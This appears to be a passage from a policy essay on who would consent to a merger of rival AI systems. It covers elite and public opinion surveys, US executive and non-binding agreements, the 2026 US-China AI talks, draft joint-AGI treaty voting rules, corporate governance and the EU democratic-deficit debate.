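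For an AI merger, the unadjusted figures matter more. If negotiators' preferences differ from their citizens' because negotiators are better educated, for example, the merged system will still pursue the negotiators' preferences. Kertzer's adjustment only explains this gap, though it does suggest that a body chosen to resemble the population would close much of it. A high correlation can also hide a large gap. If elite support for every proposal were 20 percentage points higher than public support, the correlation would still be 1.

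Kertzer also collected 26 studies that ran the same experiment on elites and ordinary people. Only 19 of the 162 experimental effects, or about 12 per cent, clearly differed between the two groups. Guntermann and Lenz confirmed this result but questioned how much it shows. They set aside 23 effects that were placebos or otherwise irrelevant. Of the other 139, only 28 were clear effects on the public and only 30 on elites, and the two groups will look alike whenever an experiment affects neither of them. The groups differed in 43 per cent of the cases where the public clearly reacted and in 63 per cent of those where elites did. These higher figures may overstate the difference, because selecting cases in which one group reacted strongly also selects those in which it did so by chance. Guntermann and Lenz consider the numbers too small for firm conclusions.

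Bram, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Dallas, ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public. All three groups were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the opportunity. The tendency was strongest among committed ideologues, politicians in highly competitive districts and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening. If voters felt the same way about an AI merger, close agreement between leaders and voters would not protect a permanent minority, because the majority might gladly ratify a system that locked in its own values at that minority's expense.

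### What leaders believe the public wants

Leaders who want to follow public opinion can misjudge it. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared what foreign policy elites believed about public opinion on 24 questions with what the public thought. It used seven pairs of American surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 elites and 13,687 members of the public. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was.

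Earlier research found that politicians tend to overestimate how far voters agree with them on domestic issues. Kertzer and colleagues found that elites underestimate this agreement on foreign policy, and attribute the error mainly to a stereotype of Americans as inward-looking that dates from between the world wars. In a further experiment, elites underestimated how strongly the public responds to cues from international organisations.

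In the simplest models of ratification, negotiators know what their voters would accept. Real negotiators who overestimate how much their citizens value national control might avoid a referendum they could have won. They might also bargain hard for that control and give up something their citizens value more. The resulting merger would misrepresent the public even if the negotiators tried to represent it.

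### AI company staff and the public

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, put mostly the same questions to 1,334 employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and to 10,980 US adults. Of the staff, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers.

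These differences in forecasts need not reflect different values. Someone might expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and still want to stop AI development. The two groups also seemed to reason alike about unemployment. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

People who want the same things from a merged system could still disagree about a merger because their forecasts differ. Someone who expects extremely capable AI within four years may accept a poor deal to end an arms race, while someone who thinks the danger is decades away would hold out for a better one. Better information could narrow this kind of disagreement. Staff at AI companies see more of the technology than the public does, but people who already expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join these companies.

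### AI researchers and the public on regulation

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, did ask about policy. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults. The questions concerned AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that can perceive and feel things from its own point of view. The two groups made similar forecasts. When Dreksler and colleagues asked for the year by which such AI would be 50 per cent likely to exist, the median answer in both groups was 2050. Their views on what to do about it differed much more:

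| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Researchers who agreed | Public who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build it | 17% | 41% |
| Governments should regulate it now | 41% | 66% |
| Developers should begin adding safeguards now | 68% | 85% |
| It is more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 46% | 59% |

The public was 17 to 25 percentage points more cautious than the researchers on the three policy statements. Each respondent rated seven of the fourteen statements, chosen at random, so each figure comes from about half of the sample. Even so, sampling error is very unlikely to explain gaps this wide.

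Some of the disagreement may still be about facts, since the public was also more likely to think such AI dangerous. Some of it concerns the timing of regulation, since large majorities of both groups, 78 per cent of researchers and 70 per cent of the public, rejected the idea that governments should never regulate this kind of AI. The public was also divided, with 41 per cent agreeing that developers should never build it and 31 per cent disagreeing.

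### Whom the public trusts to decide

In November and December 2025, Anthropic (2026) polled nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. The most popular hope was curing diseases, which 48 per cent ranked in their top three, while 64 per cent feared job losses. According to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*, a news report on the poll, 15 per cent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 43 per cent who trusted independent experts. More than 70 per cent thought the government should play a role in regulating AI.

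A merger negotiated only by company executives would therefore start with very little public trust. A merger negotiated by governments might start with more, although people who want their government to regulate AI companies may not want it to combine the country's AI with a rival's.

The poll's questions about hopes come closer to providing the information a merged system would need, but they don't measure how people would divide resources. Someone who ranks curing diseases among their top three hopes might want either 5 or 50 per cent of the system's resources devoted to it.

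### Support for a world government

A poll about world government comes closer to measuring whether people would accept a common authority over several countries. For *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli (2024) surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. They randomly divided respondents into groups and varied how they described the proposed government. One group received no details. Another read that the government would be democratic, with elections or other ways for people worldwide to take part. A third read that it would deal only with global issues, such as climate change, poverty and peace, and leave everything else to national governments. A fourth read both descriptions.

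| Description | Support, counting countries equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Global issues only | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and global issues only | 69% | 72% |

In eleven of the countries, most respondents rejected a world government when it was described without details. When it was described as both democratic and limited to global issues, most supported it in every country except the United States. There, 70 per cent of those who answered opposed the version without details, and 55 per cent opposed the democratic, limited version.

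Across all the versions, 31 per cent of the American sample skipped the question, compared with 2 per cent of the whole international sample. If the same proportion skipped the fullest version, American support for it could be between 31 and 62 per cent, depending on how those people would have answered.

Support was generally lower in more powerful countries. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people there may fear losing their privileged position. Citizens of the countries in an AI merger might have the same fear, since those countries would be the ones with the most powerful AI systems.

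China does not fit this pattern well. About 71 per cent of Chinese respondents supported the fullest version, but only 6 per cent supported it strongly, the lowest share in any of the 17 countries. Another 39 per cent chose "somewhat support". None of the 1,263 Chinese respondents skipped the question. They may all have had an opinion, but mild approval may also seem the safest answer where political criticism can be risky. They might also understand "democratic" differently, since Ghassim and Pauli note that the meaning of democracy varies between countries. Online surveys also miss people without internet access.

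These results describe only the Chinese public. The surveys that matched leaders with citizens did not include China, so they cannot show how far Chinese leaders' views differ from those of their population. This leaves the principal-agent gap unmeasured on the Chinese side of a merger between US and Chinese AI systems.

Some people probably supported the democratic version of a world government because voters could change its policies, and their support would not carry over to a merged system with fixed goals. The "global issues only" version neither mentioned elections nor ruled them out.

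People may not demand a say in a merger even if they have a right to one. Scholars often criticise global governance for its democratic deficit, meaning that people have less control over an institution than its power calls for. Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* reports experiments in 17 countries, which found that most people did not regard global governance as highly undemocratic. A merger might therefore meet little protest, but that would indicate only that people saw it as legitimate.

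### Whether people's answers are stable

Few people have considered whether they want a world government, and probably fewer have considered whether they want governments to merge their AI systems. When pollsters ask about an unfamiliar subject, some people make up an answer on the spot. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers "non-attitudes". If many respondents do this, a poll can show majority support for a merger even though hardly anyone has a settled opinion about it.

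A thoughtful person could support a democratic world government but not an unspecified one, so Ghassim and Pauli's results do not prove that people's opinions were unstable. Still, it is puzzling that calling the government democratic raised support by 19 percentage points and limiting it to global issues raised it by 18, yet doing both raised it by only 21. Perhaps either feature was enough to persuade the same people, while most others opposed a world government in any form. Or perhaps any reassuring phrase would have had a similar effect. Testing a pleasant but irrelevant description would help to distinguish these explanations.

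The name of a proposal also affects support for it. Although most Americans who answered rejected a "world government", Ghassim and Pauli cite other surveys in which majorities of Americans supported a "global democracy" that included a world parliament and a global government. If a merger were put to a referendum, the governments that negotiated it might also choose its name.

Leaders can influence public opinion before surveys measure it. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in the *Conclusion* to a book on international organisations, report that citizens adjust their opinions of these bodies when elites publicly praise or criticise them. A government could campaign for a merger of AI systems and then cite polls showing public support. Leaders and citizens would appear to agree, but only because citizens had adopted their leaders' views.

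Many people also have mixed feelings about AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews with Claude users in 159 countries, who tended to feel both hope and alarm rather than dividing into optimists and pessimists. These users volunteered and do not represent the world's population, but if others feel similarly, their survey answers could depend on whether a question brings their hopes or their fears to mind.

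However, a survey in the United States and four Western European countries found no sign that people exaggerated their support for a costly global climate scheme to sound generous. The researchers checked this with a list experiment, in which respondents report how many items on a list they support without revealing which ones. Six in ten people preferred a political programme that included the scheme, even though it would cost their country money. In an American pilot study, Ghassim and Pauli found that many people who chose "no opinion" wrote comments that expressed one.

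People may have firmer views about their priorities than about institutions. Someone who has never thought about merging AI systems could still be sure that curing diseases matters more than winning an arms race. Surveys of these priorities could help negotiators choose a merged system's goals. A yes-or-no poll on the merger itself would be much weaker evidence of consent, particularly if the merger could not be undone and people's answers might change within months.

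### The size and direction of the gap

The surveys support the assumption that negotiators and the public differ, but the gap is moderate. Confidence in international organisations differs by about 13 per cent of the length of the scale. The differences between AI researchers and the American public over policy are larger, at roughly a fifth of respondents. Both findings indicate that the people closest to the decision would probably be more comfortable than the public with building a powerful common system. However, the evidence about AI comes almost entirely from the United States, and little of it covers presidents, ministers or chief executives.

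None of these surveys asked people how a shared AI should divide its resources, so they cannot show whether the gap in the two-country example is realistic. To find out, researchers would need to put that question to officials, company executives and the public in each country before any campaign began, then ask the same people again some months later. They would also need to report the range of answers within each group, because an average can hide strong disagreement.

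## How governments and firms now bind others

Citizens who disagree with their leaders about an AI merger can act on that disagreement only if they or their legislature have a chance to refuse, and often they don't. Presidents now conclude most US international agreements without a vote on the finished text, and the 2026 AI talks between Washington and Beijing produced no treaty for either country's legislature to approve. Two companies that combined their AI systems would have to consult even fewer people.

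### From treaties to executive agreements

The US Constitution describes one procedure for international agreements. The president negotiates a treaty and can ratify it only if two thirds of the senators present consent. Presidents have used this procedure less and less. *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020) reports that Bill Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, George W. Bush about 12 and Barack Obama about 5. Donald Trump sent five in his first three and a half years.

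Presidents rely instead on executive agreements, which bind the country under international law but do not need the two-thirds vote. These have made up well over 90 per cent of US agreements since the late 1930s. Most rest on a statute in which Congress authorised a class of agreements in advance, often with little guidance about their content. Others rest on an earlier treaty or on the president's own constitutional powers. Such an agreement can bind the country before Congress or the public knows it exists. Many of the statutes once let Congress cancel an agreement before it took effect, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional. Congress often responded by deleting the veto and leaving the president's authority in place.

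Some executive agreements commit the United States to things only Congress can do. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2020) describe a deal that the United States and Sudan reportedly signed in October 2020 to settle claims from the 1998 bombings of US embassies in East Africa. It required the United States to pass a law restoring Sudan's immunity from certain lawsuits. A side agreement apparently contained the wording of the law and gave Sudan a veto over any changes. An AI merger could put Congress in the same position if it required new laws or money and the other government refused to reopen the text.

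Congress requires the State Department to report executive agreements to it, each with a one-page memo citing the agreement's legal authority. These memos were not public, so Hathaway and her co-authors sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained 5,689 of them, covering unclassified agreements from January 1989 to January 2017. Over two years, they and a team of research assistants compared the memos with three databases of agreements and rated every legal authority the memos cited.

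The government's main public database contained only 31 per cent of the agreements described in the memos. A commercial database had the text of 83 per cent, and State Department lawyers said they found it more reliable than their own. Another 605 memos described agreements whose text appeared in none of the three databases. The commercial database also held more than 2,000 agreements for which the State Department had produced no memo, including one that kept close to 10,000 American troops in Afghanistan. Not all of these gaps mean that officials failed to tell Congress. The department had misfiled its records on the Afghan agreement, and some of the other agreements may not have needed reporting.

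The legal citations were often weak. About 44 per cent of the memos cited at least one law that expressly allowed the president to conclude international agreements. Another 32 per cent relied on something vaguer, such as permission to give foreign aid. In 17 per cent, the laws cited gave no such power, although three quarters of those memos also cited the president's constitutional authority. These figures are better evidence of how carelessly the executive justified itself to Congress than of how many agreements were unlawful, because Hathaway and colleagues judged only what the memos cited, and better authority may sometimes have existed. Until 2014, analysts also usually wrote the memos without a lawyer's review. Congress rarely noticed weak citations, and none of the former committee staff whom the researchers interviewed had ever checked whether a cited law supported the agreement.

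A US president who wanted to merge AI systems with an ally might be able to use an existing law. *International Agreements* (2026), a Government Accountability Office report to Congress, describes a statute that lets the Defense Department sign memorandums with other countries to develop military equipment jointly. Under this and other powers, the department made 303 arrangements for acquiring equipment between 2021 and 2025, worth $64 billion. The statute covers allies and friendly countries, so it probably would not cover China.

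### Agreements with no legal force

Governments can also make agreements that are not legally binding. For *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway collected over 2,400 non-binding agreements and more than 800 less formal joint statements from 34 US agencies. They searched public websites, filed 23 requests for documents and sued three departments. The collection is far from complete. The Defense Department alone identified about 6,000 documents that might qualify but had handed over only several hundred when the study appeared.

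The importance of some of these deals counts for more than their number. They include the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and the American pledge to cut emissions under the Paris Agreement. Majorities in both houses of Congress voted against the Iran deal but could not stop it. President Obama carried out the American side by waiving sanctions under powers Congress had already given him. Secretary of State John Kerry said "you can't pass a treaty anymore" when a congressional committee asked why the deal was not a treaty.

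Two governments could start replacing their AI systems with a merged one under a memorandum that has no legal force. Once the merged system was running, neither government could undo the merger by pointing out that the memorandum had never been binding. The usual defence of non-binding agreements, that they take little away from voters, therefore fails for an AI merger. It is reasonable for most such agreements, because no court can enforce them and the next president can abandon them at once, as Trump abandoned the Iran deal in 2018.

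A merger would also remove one of the main reasons governments choose a binding treaty, which is doubt that the other side will keep its word. Before a weapons reduction agreement in the early 2000s, George W. Bush proposed a non-binding deal, but Vladimir Putin insisted on a binding one, partly to hold the United States to it. Two governments that could inspect a merged system while building it would rely on the system to hold each other to the deal, so they would have less reason to wait for a ratification vote.

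Together these points suggest that the United States would most likely enter a merger through a non-binding memorandum or an executive agreement, carried out under powers the president already has. Congress could still obstruct the merger by refusing to pay for new chips or by forbidding the transfer of American technology, but only if it learned about the deal in time.

### What Congress learns, and when

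In December 2022, Congress strengthened the Case-Zablocki Act, the 1972 law on reporting executive agreements. Since September 2023, the State Department has had to tell Congress each month which agreements the government signed and which took effect in the previous month. The department must explain the legal authority for each agreement and publish its text within 120 days after it takes effect. For the first time, the rules cover non-binding agreements that are likely to have a significant impact on foreign policy.

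However, the law exempts non-binding agreements made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. This exemption is very important for a merger because the systems that rival governments most want to combine might be military. If their defence ministries signed a non-binding memorandum, the reporting rules might not apply. Binding agreements made under the same authority must still be reported to Congress, though the public may not see the classified ones.

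GAO checked how well the new rules worked between October 2023 and March 2025. Its *International Commitments* (2026) found that the State Department had reported 311 agreements to Congress, 90 of them late. One agreement from early November 2024 did not reach Congress until the end of March 2025. If replacing the chips took several months, as in *AI 2027*, a similar delay could keep an agreement from Congress until it was too late to refuse. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the only legal basis the department gave for non-binding agreements was a blanket statement about the president's power to conduct foreign affairs.

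The State Department did worse at publishing agreements. *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements* (Anderson, 2026) reports that, in GAO's sample, the department eventually published about 86 per cent of what it should have, but only 53 per cent on time. Anderson is an editor at Lawfare, a national security publication that sued the department in March 2026. By then, he writes, the department had not posted the text of any binding agreement that had taken effect since the previous June. As a plaintiff, Lawfare has an interest in making the record look bad. But Hollis, a law professor who once worked in the department's treaty office, agrees in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (2026) that compliance has worsened since the audit period ended. He thinks officials have little incentive to comply because they build careers by negotiating agreements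 and get no thanks for reporting them.

In August 2026, a federal judge let most of Lawfare's case go ahead. He held that a media organisation can sue over specific agreements that the State Department should have published, such as a minerals deal with Ukraine, but rejected a broader claim about the department's general policy (Law.co, *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State*, 2026). The same judge dismissed a challenge to the arrangement for sending deportees to a prison in El Salvador, because the five non-profit groups that brought it could not show that winning would remedy their injuries (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Prevails in Legal Fight Over US-El Salvador Migrant Pact*). Americans may therefore find it easier to sue for the text of a merger agreement than to challenge its terms.

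Even perfect reporting would only tell Congress what the president had done. The Cato Institute proposes automatically cutting off money for any agreement that the executive reports late. It also wants more laws that prevent an agreement from taking effect until Congress has had it for a fixed time. Congress already imposes such a wait on agreements to share civil nuclear technology. For a merger of AI systems, a waiting period would be far more useful than later publication, provided neither side could begin replacing its systems until the period ended.

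### Parliamentary approval in Britain and China

Under a 2010 Act, British ministers must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before they ratify it, but they don't have to hold a debate or a vote. If the House of Commons votes against the treaty in that time, ministers can give their reasons for going ahead and start another 21 days. The Commons can then object again, so in principle it can block a treaty indefinitely. It never used this power in the decade after the Act passed. The House of Lords can only make ministers explain why they want to ratify. The Act lets ministers skip the wait in exceptional cases, and it does not cover non-binding memorandums. A government that called its rival's AI an emergency might avoid the procedure altogether, unless the merger required changes to domestic law.

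In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a group of about 170 legislators, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. These include political treaties and any agreement that conflicts with Chinese law. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve many lesser agreements itself. An AI merger concluded as a formal treaty would almost certainly go to the Standing Committee. China could therefore hold a legislative vote on a merger that an American president never submitted to Congress. But the Communist Party controls who sits on the committee and what it considers, so its approval would be weak evidence of what Chinese citizens wanted.

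### The US-China talks of 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) saw this as significant but advised the two sides to exchange technical methods for testing and securing AI rather than aim for a binding treaty or even shared norms.

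It was uncertain who would take part in the talks. At a 2024 meeting in Geneva, the United States had sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to trade. In 2026 there were rumours that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders. Other people with a great deal at stake were not included. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of comments by specialists, Feifei Hung observes that talks between Washington and Beijing increasingly determine Taiwan's fate without Taiwan's participation. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a merger would affect it even if the agreement never mentioned Taiwan.

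After another summit in September, the US government announced a formal AI dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC after the trip that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's account of the meeting included a more general statement that AI should stay under human control.

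*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Human involvement in a military decision could mean that an officer approves each target, or only that an officer switches on an autonomous system in the morning and reads its report at night. Without a text, legislators had nothing to ratify, and they cannot tell which of these the leaders meant or whether either side has broken its word.

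The 2026 talks are only modest evidence about a merger. Each country could keep humans in charge of its own weapons whatever the other did, so the leaders may have seen no need for a treaty. In 2024, Xi and Joe Biden also affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, without a formal agreement. Legislatures have sometimes voted on larger military bargains. In 2010, the US Senate approved the New START treaty with Russia, which limited both countries' nuclear weapons, by 71 votes to 26. Still, the 2026 talks show that leaders can announce an understanding about military AI and leave its meaning to be worked out in private.

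### The case for executive discretion

Speed is one good reason for executives to avoid legislatures, besides the domestic advantages leaders can gain from negotiating abroad. Officials told Bradley and his co-authors that a non-binding agreement might need only an exchange of emails with the State Department's treaty office, whereas a binding one can take some foreign partners years. In an arms race, a delay of even a few weeks might make a deal impossible.

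Non-binding agreements also let governments that distrust each other begin cooperating cautiously. A Justice Department official described them to Bradley and colleagues as "trust-building exercises" and said his division tended to use them with countries such as China, India and Russia. Governments might never begin cooperating on AI if they had to start with a treaty.

Secrecy can make a compromise possible too. In 1962, President Kennedy secretly promised to remove American nuclear missiles from Turkey, which helped end the Cuban missile crisis. He might not have been able to make that promise if Congress had first debated it in public. Governments negotiating over AI would have other secrets to protect as well, such as weaknesses in their own systems that an enemy could exploit.

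The Senate also represents the public imperfectly. If every senator votes, 34 can block a treaty. The 17 least populous states have 34 senators but less than 8 per cent of the US population. A president who bypassed those senators to prevent a catastrophic war could fairly claim to be acting for the majority.

These arguments support talking in private and reaching temporary agreements quickly, but they don't show that a president should make a permanent merger alone. Kennedy's promise concerned a small number of missiles, and a later president could have sent others. A merger would change who held power in both countries, and nobody could reverse it. Its goals would also have to become known eventually, though a government could publish them and still keep the technical details secret for good.

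Congress could approve a merger by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993, so 34 senators alone could not block it. Such a vote might also reassure the other side. Bradley and his co-authors note that a foreign partner can learn from open debate in a legislature how much support an agreement has, which it cannot learn from a minister's promise.

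### Who decides under the draft AI treaties

Forethought's January 2026 plan for a joint AGI project sets out voting rules in unusual detail, so readers can work out who could choose the AI's goals. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other founders would together hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that had not trained powerful AI without permission or attacked members. Newcomers could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

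To set the AI's goals, a coalition would need two thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders. The table assumes that every share carries a vote and that the eight smaller founders divide their 15 per cent equally.

| Coalition | Share of votes | Founders | Could it set the AI's goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | 1 | No |
| United States and five other founders | 61.4% | 6 | No |
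| The same six, with 5.3% from other countries | 66.7% | 6 | Yes |
| All nine founders | 67% | 9 | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 | No |

No coalition could set the goals without the United States. The nine founders together could set them over the objections of every other country, although they have only about 9 per cent of the world's population. Any four founders could block a decision, however few shares they held. China could join later and buy shares, but it could not block a decision alone even if it bought the whole 23 per cent.

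The United States might have even more power than this. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes. If they bought the whole 23 per cent, and the project counted only the shares that could vote, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. The same would be true before anyone had bought those shares, which may be when the members first chose the AI's goals. The United States could then meet the two-thirds requirement alone and would need only five other founders to agree.

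The draft treaty text in the appendix drops even the condition that the founders agree, and requires two thirds of the votes. If only voting shares counted, the American government could set the AI's goals by itself. This may be an oversight, since Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. But a legislature that had to ratify the text quickly could easily fail to notice the omission.

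The draft does not say how each country should ratify the treaty, and it allows two thirds of the votes to amend the treaty. A parliament could therefore approve one version and its country later be bound by another, perhaps against its own government's vote. A merger treaty could avoid this by requiring every member's legislature to approve any change in the system's goals, though this would make mistakes harder to correct.

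Treaties to prevent superintelligence raise fewer of these questions, because they set no goals for a common AI. A draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the size of AI training runs, track AI chips and ban research that leads toward superintelligence. Smaller countries might reasonably object to the leaders' influence, and the ban would restrict researchers who had no say in it. But the members could relax the limits later. A legislature could understand most of what it was accepting and would still have decisions to make afterwards.

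### When companies combine their AI systems

Two AI companies could merge their systems without a treaty. If the companies themselves merged, their boards would have to agree. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies because they are incorporated there, would usually also require approval from the holders of a majority of the voting shares. Shareholder approval is a weak check when one person controls most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, although he owns a much smaller share of the company.

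The companies could also stay separate and combine only their AI, through a licence or a joint venture. Shareholders would generally have no vote unless a company was disposing of nearly all its assets. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of a smaller AI company, Inflection, and paid to license its models without buying the company. If one firm can do this, two firms could probably build a joint successor to their AI systems with only their boards' approval.

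Competition authorities can block a merger or demand changes to it, and they can examine looser deals too, as Britain's authority did with Microsoft and Inflection before clearing the arrangement. Governments can also stop foreign investment that threatens national security. But competition authorities mainly consider whether a deal would raise prices or weaken competition. They have no test for whether the merged system's goals are fair to the people it would affect. They could therefore clear a merger that creates a system with objectionable goals, or block one whose system would have admirable goals, depending on how the deal affects competition.

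In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised something close to a merger. It would stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, and left the details to individual agreements.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to success still means anything in practice. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival met those conditions. Its 2018 charter is a policy statement, not a contract, so a competitor or a member of the public would struggle to enforce it. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. A non-profit foundation appoints the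 board, but investors and employees own most of the shares and could lose heavily if OpenAI stood aside. Even if OpenAI wanted to keep the promise, competition authorities might object to one leading company agreeing to stop competing with another.

The public purpose of such a company gives citizens little control over it. In Delaware, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance profit against that purpose. OpenAI's non-profit foundation adds some public oversight, because state attorneys general supervise charities, and those of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before OpenAI reorganised. But only voters in those two states elect them, and their job is to protect the charity's mission, not to find out what the world's population wants.

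Customers have no vote because company law gives control mainly to those who invest. Shareholders can lose their money if the business fails, while unhappy customers can go elsewhere and everyone else can rely on the law for protection. This arrangement is sensible when two breweries merge, but it works much less well when the leading AI companies do, because customers may have no comparable system to switch to and people who never used either product may still be affected.

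A company could choose to let its users vote on changes to its policies, as Facebook did from 2009, but those votes were binding only if 30 per cent of users took part. In December 2012, Facebook proposed to end them. About 670,000 people voted, nearly nine in ten of them against the proposal. Facebook had around a billion users, so the result would have been binding only with about 300 million votes, and the company ended the voting system.

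## The European Union and the democratic-deficit debate

A country that signs an executive agreement still makes its own laws, but the members of the European Union have given up part of that freedom. Since the 1950s they have built common institutions whose laws bind all of them, including governments that voted against those laws. Critics have complained for decades that the Union has a democratic deficit, meaning a lack of popular control. Defenders answer that it is about as democratic as such a body can or should be. Both sides can draw on long experience of the Union, but nobody has experience of an AI merger.

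### How the member states share power

The Union rests on treaties that all 27 member states ratified. Each government nominates one member of the European Commission, which proposes laws. Most proposals then need approval from both the Council, where ministers from the member governments vote, and the European Parliament, which citizens elect every five years. A proposal usually passes the Council if it has the support of 55 per cent of the governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the Union's population. National officials apply most of the laws, and the Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets them.

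German voters can influence a European law through the 96 Germans among the European Parliament's 720 members. They can also influence it through the Bundestag (the German parliament), the chancellor and the minister whom Germany sends to the Council. The second route resembles how citizens would influence an AI merger, except that ministers return to the Council repeatedly and voters can replace the government that instructs them.

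No other group of states has pooled as much authority for as long as the European Union, which also has unusually good records. Its Eurobarometer surveys have followed public opinion since the 1970s, and information about governments' votes in the Council has become increasingly available since 1999. Hagemann, Hobolt and Wratil (2016), in *Government Responsiveness in the European Union*, treat the Union as a "most likely case", meaning that if governments listen to their voters anywhere when they legislate together, they should do so here. Evidence that they do listen might therefore not carry over to a merger between rivals.

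### Dahl's doubts about international democracy

The political theorist Robert Dahl argues in *Can international organizations be democratic* (1999) that international organisations are not, and probably cannot become, democracies. Part of the problem is size, because the more citizens a democracy has, the less each can take part directly and the more they must delegate (Dahl, *On Democracy*, 1998). If each of the European Union's roughly 450 million people spoke for one minute at a common meeting, the meeting would last more than 850 years. But small units cannot solve large problems. Athens, which governed itself by assembly, lost its independence to Macedon. Governments might defend an AI merger on the same grounds, since two rivals may be able to end an arms race together that neither can end alone.

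Large countries can be democratic by electing representatives, so size cannot be the whole explanation. Dahl thought international bodies also lacked the conditions that make representation work. Citizens would have to know and care about international decisions as much as they do about national ones. Parties or candidates would have to compete over those decisions in public, and elected representatives would have to control the officials. The losers would also need to share some identity with the winners, which might take generations to develop. Without these conditions, Dahl expected political and bureaucratic elites to make the decisions by bargaining. He thought this was already happening in the Union, where citizens elect a parliament but mostly ratify what negotiators have agreed.

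Dahl did not regard these elites as despots. They watch public opinion because they face elections, and they restrain each other. In a permanent merger, both restraints would end once the system was running.

The economist James Tobin found Dahl's pessimism convincing. In *A comment on Dahl's skepticism* (1999), he added that the members of international organisations often differ vastly in population and are usually not all democracies. The Union requires new members to be democratic. An AI merger between the United States and China would not meet that requirement, so it would probably have a larger democratic deficit than the Union.

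### Legitimacy from participation and from results

Much of the debate relies on a distinction that the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf drew in his 1999 book *Governing in Europe*. A decision has input legitimacy if it reflects what citizens want, expressed through elections, debate and similar means. It has output legitimacy if it solves their common problems well. Scharpf linked input legitimacy to government by the people and output legitimacy to government for the people.

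Scharpf thought the Union's legitimacy had to rest mainly on results. Outvoted citizens have good reason to accept a majority's decision if they see the majority as part of their own people, and Europeans mostly did not see each other that way. Legitimacy based on results requires less shared identity, because people with little in common can still benefit from clean rivers or safe medicines. But it extends only to problems that people share and that the institution can solve.

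Scharpf thought the Union fell short of that standard. It could remove trade barriers fairly easily, because the treaties already required this and judges could enforce them. But governments with conflicting interests had to agree on any new rules to protect workers or welfare systems. He feared that countries would therefore have to cut taxes and welfare to compete for investment, even though most Europeans wanted to keep their welfare systems. *In Defence of the ‘Democratic Deficit’* (Moravcsik, 2002) replied that welfare spending had remained fairly stable and that there was little evidence of such a race to the bottom.

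Even if Moravcsik is right about welfare, Scharpf identified a risk that negotiators could easily overlook. Suppose a merged system could act on security immediately but needed both governments' approval for each new welfare programme. Its published goals might give welfare half the resources, yet it could spend far more on security because those projects would not have to wait for approval.

The European Union gained powers a few at a time, so its member states could judge how well it had used its earlier powers before granting more. People asked to approve a merged AI system would have no track record to judge.

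### The case for insulated institutions

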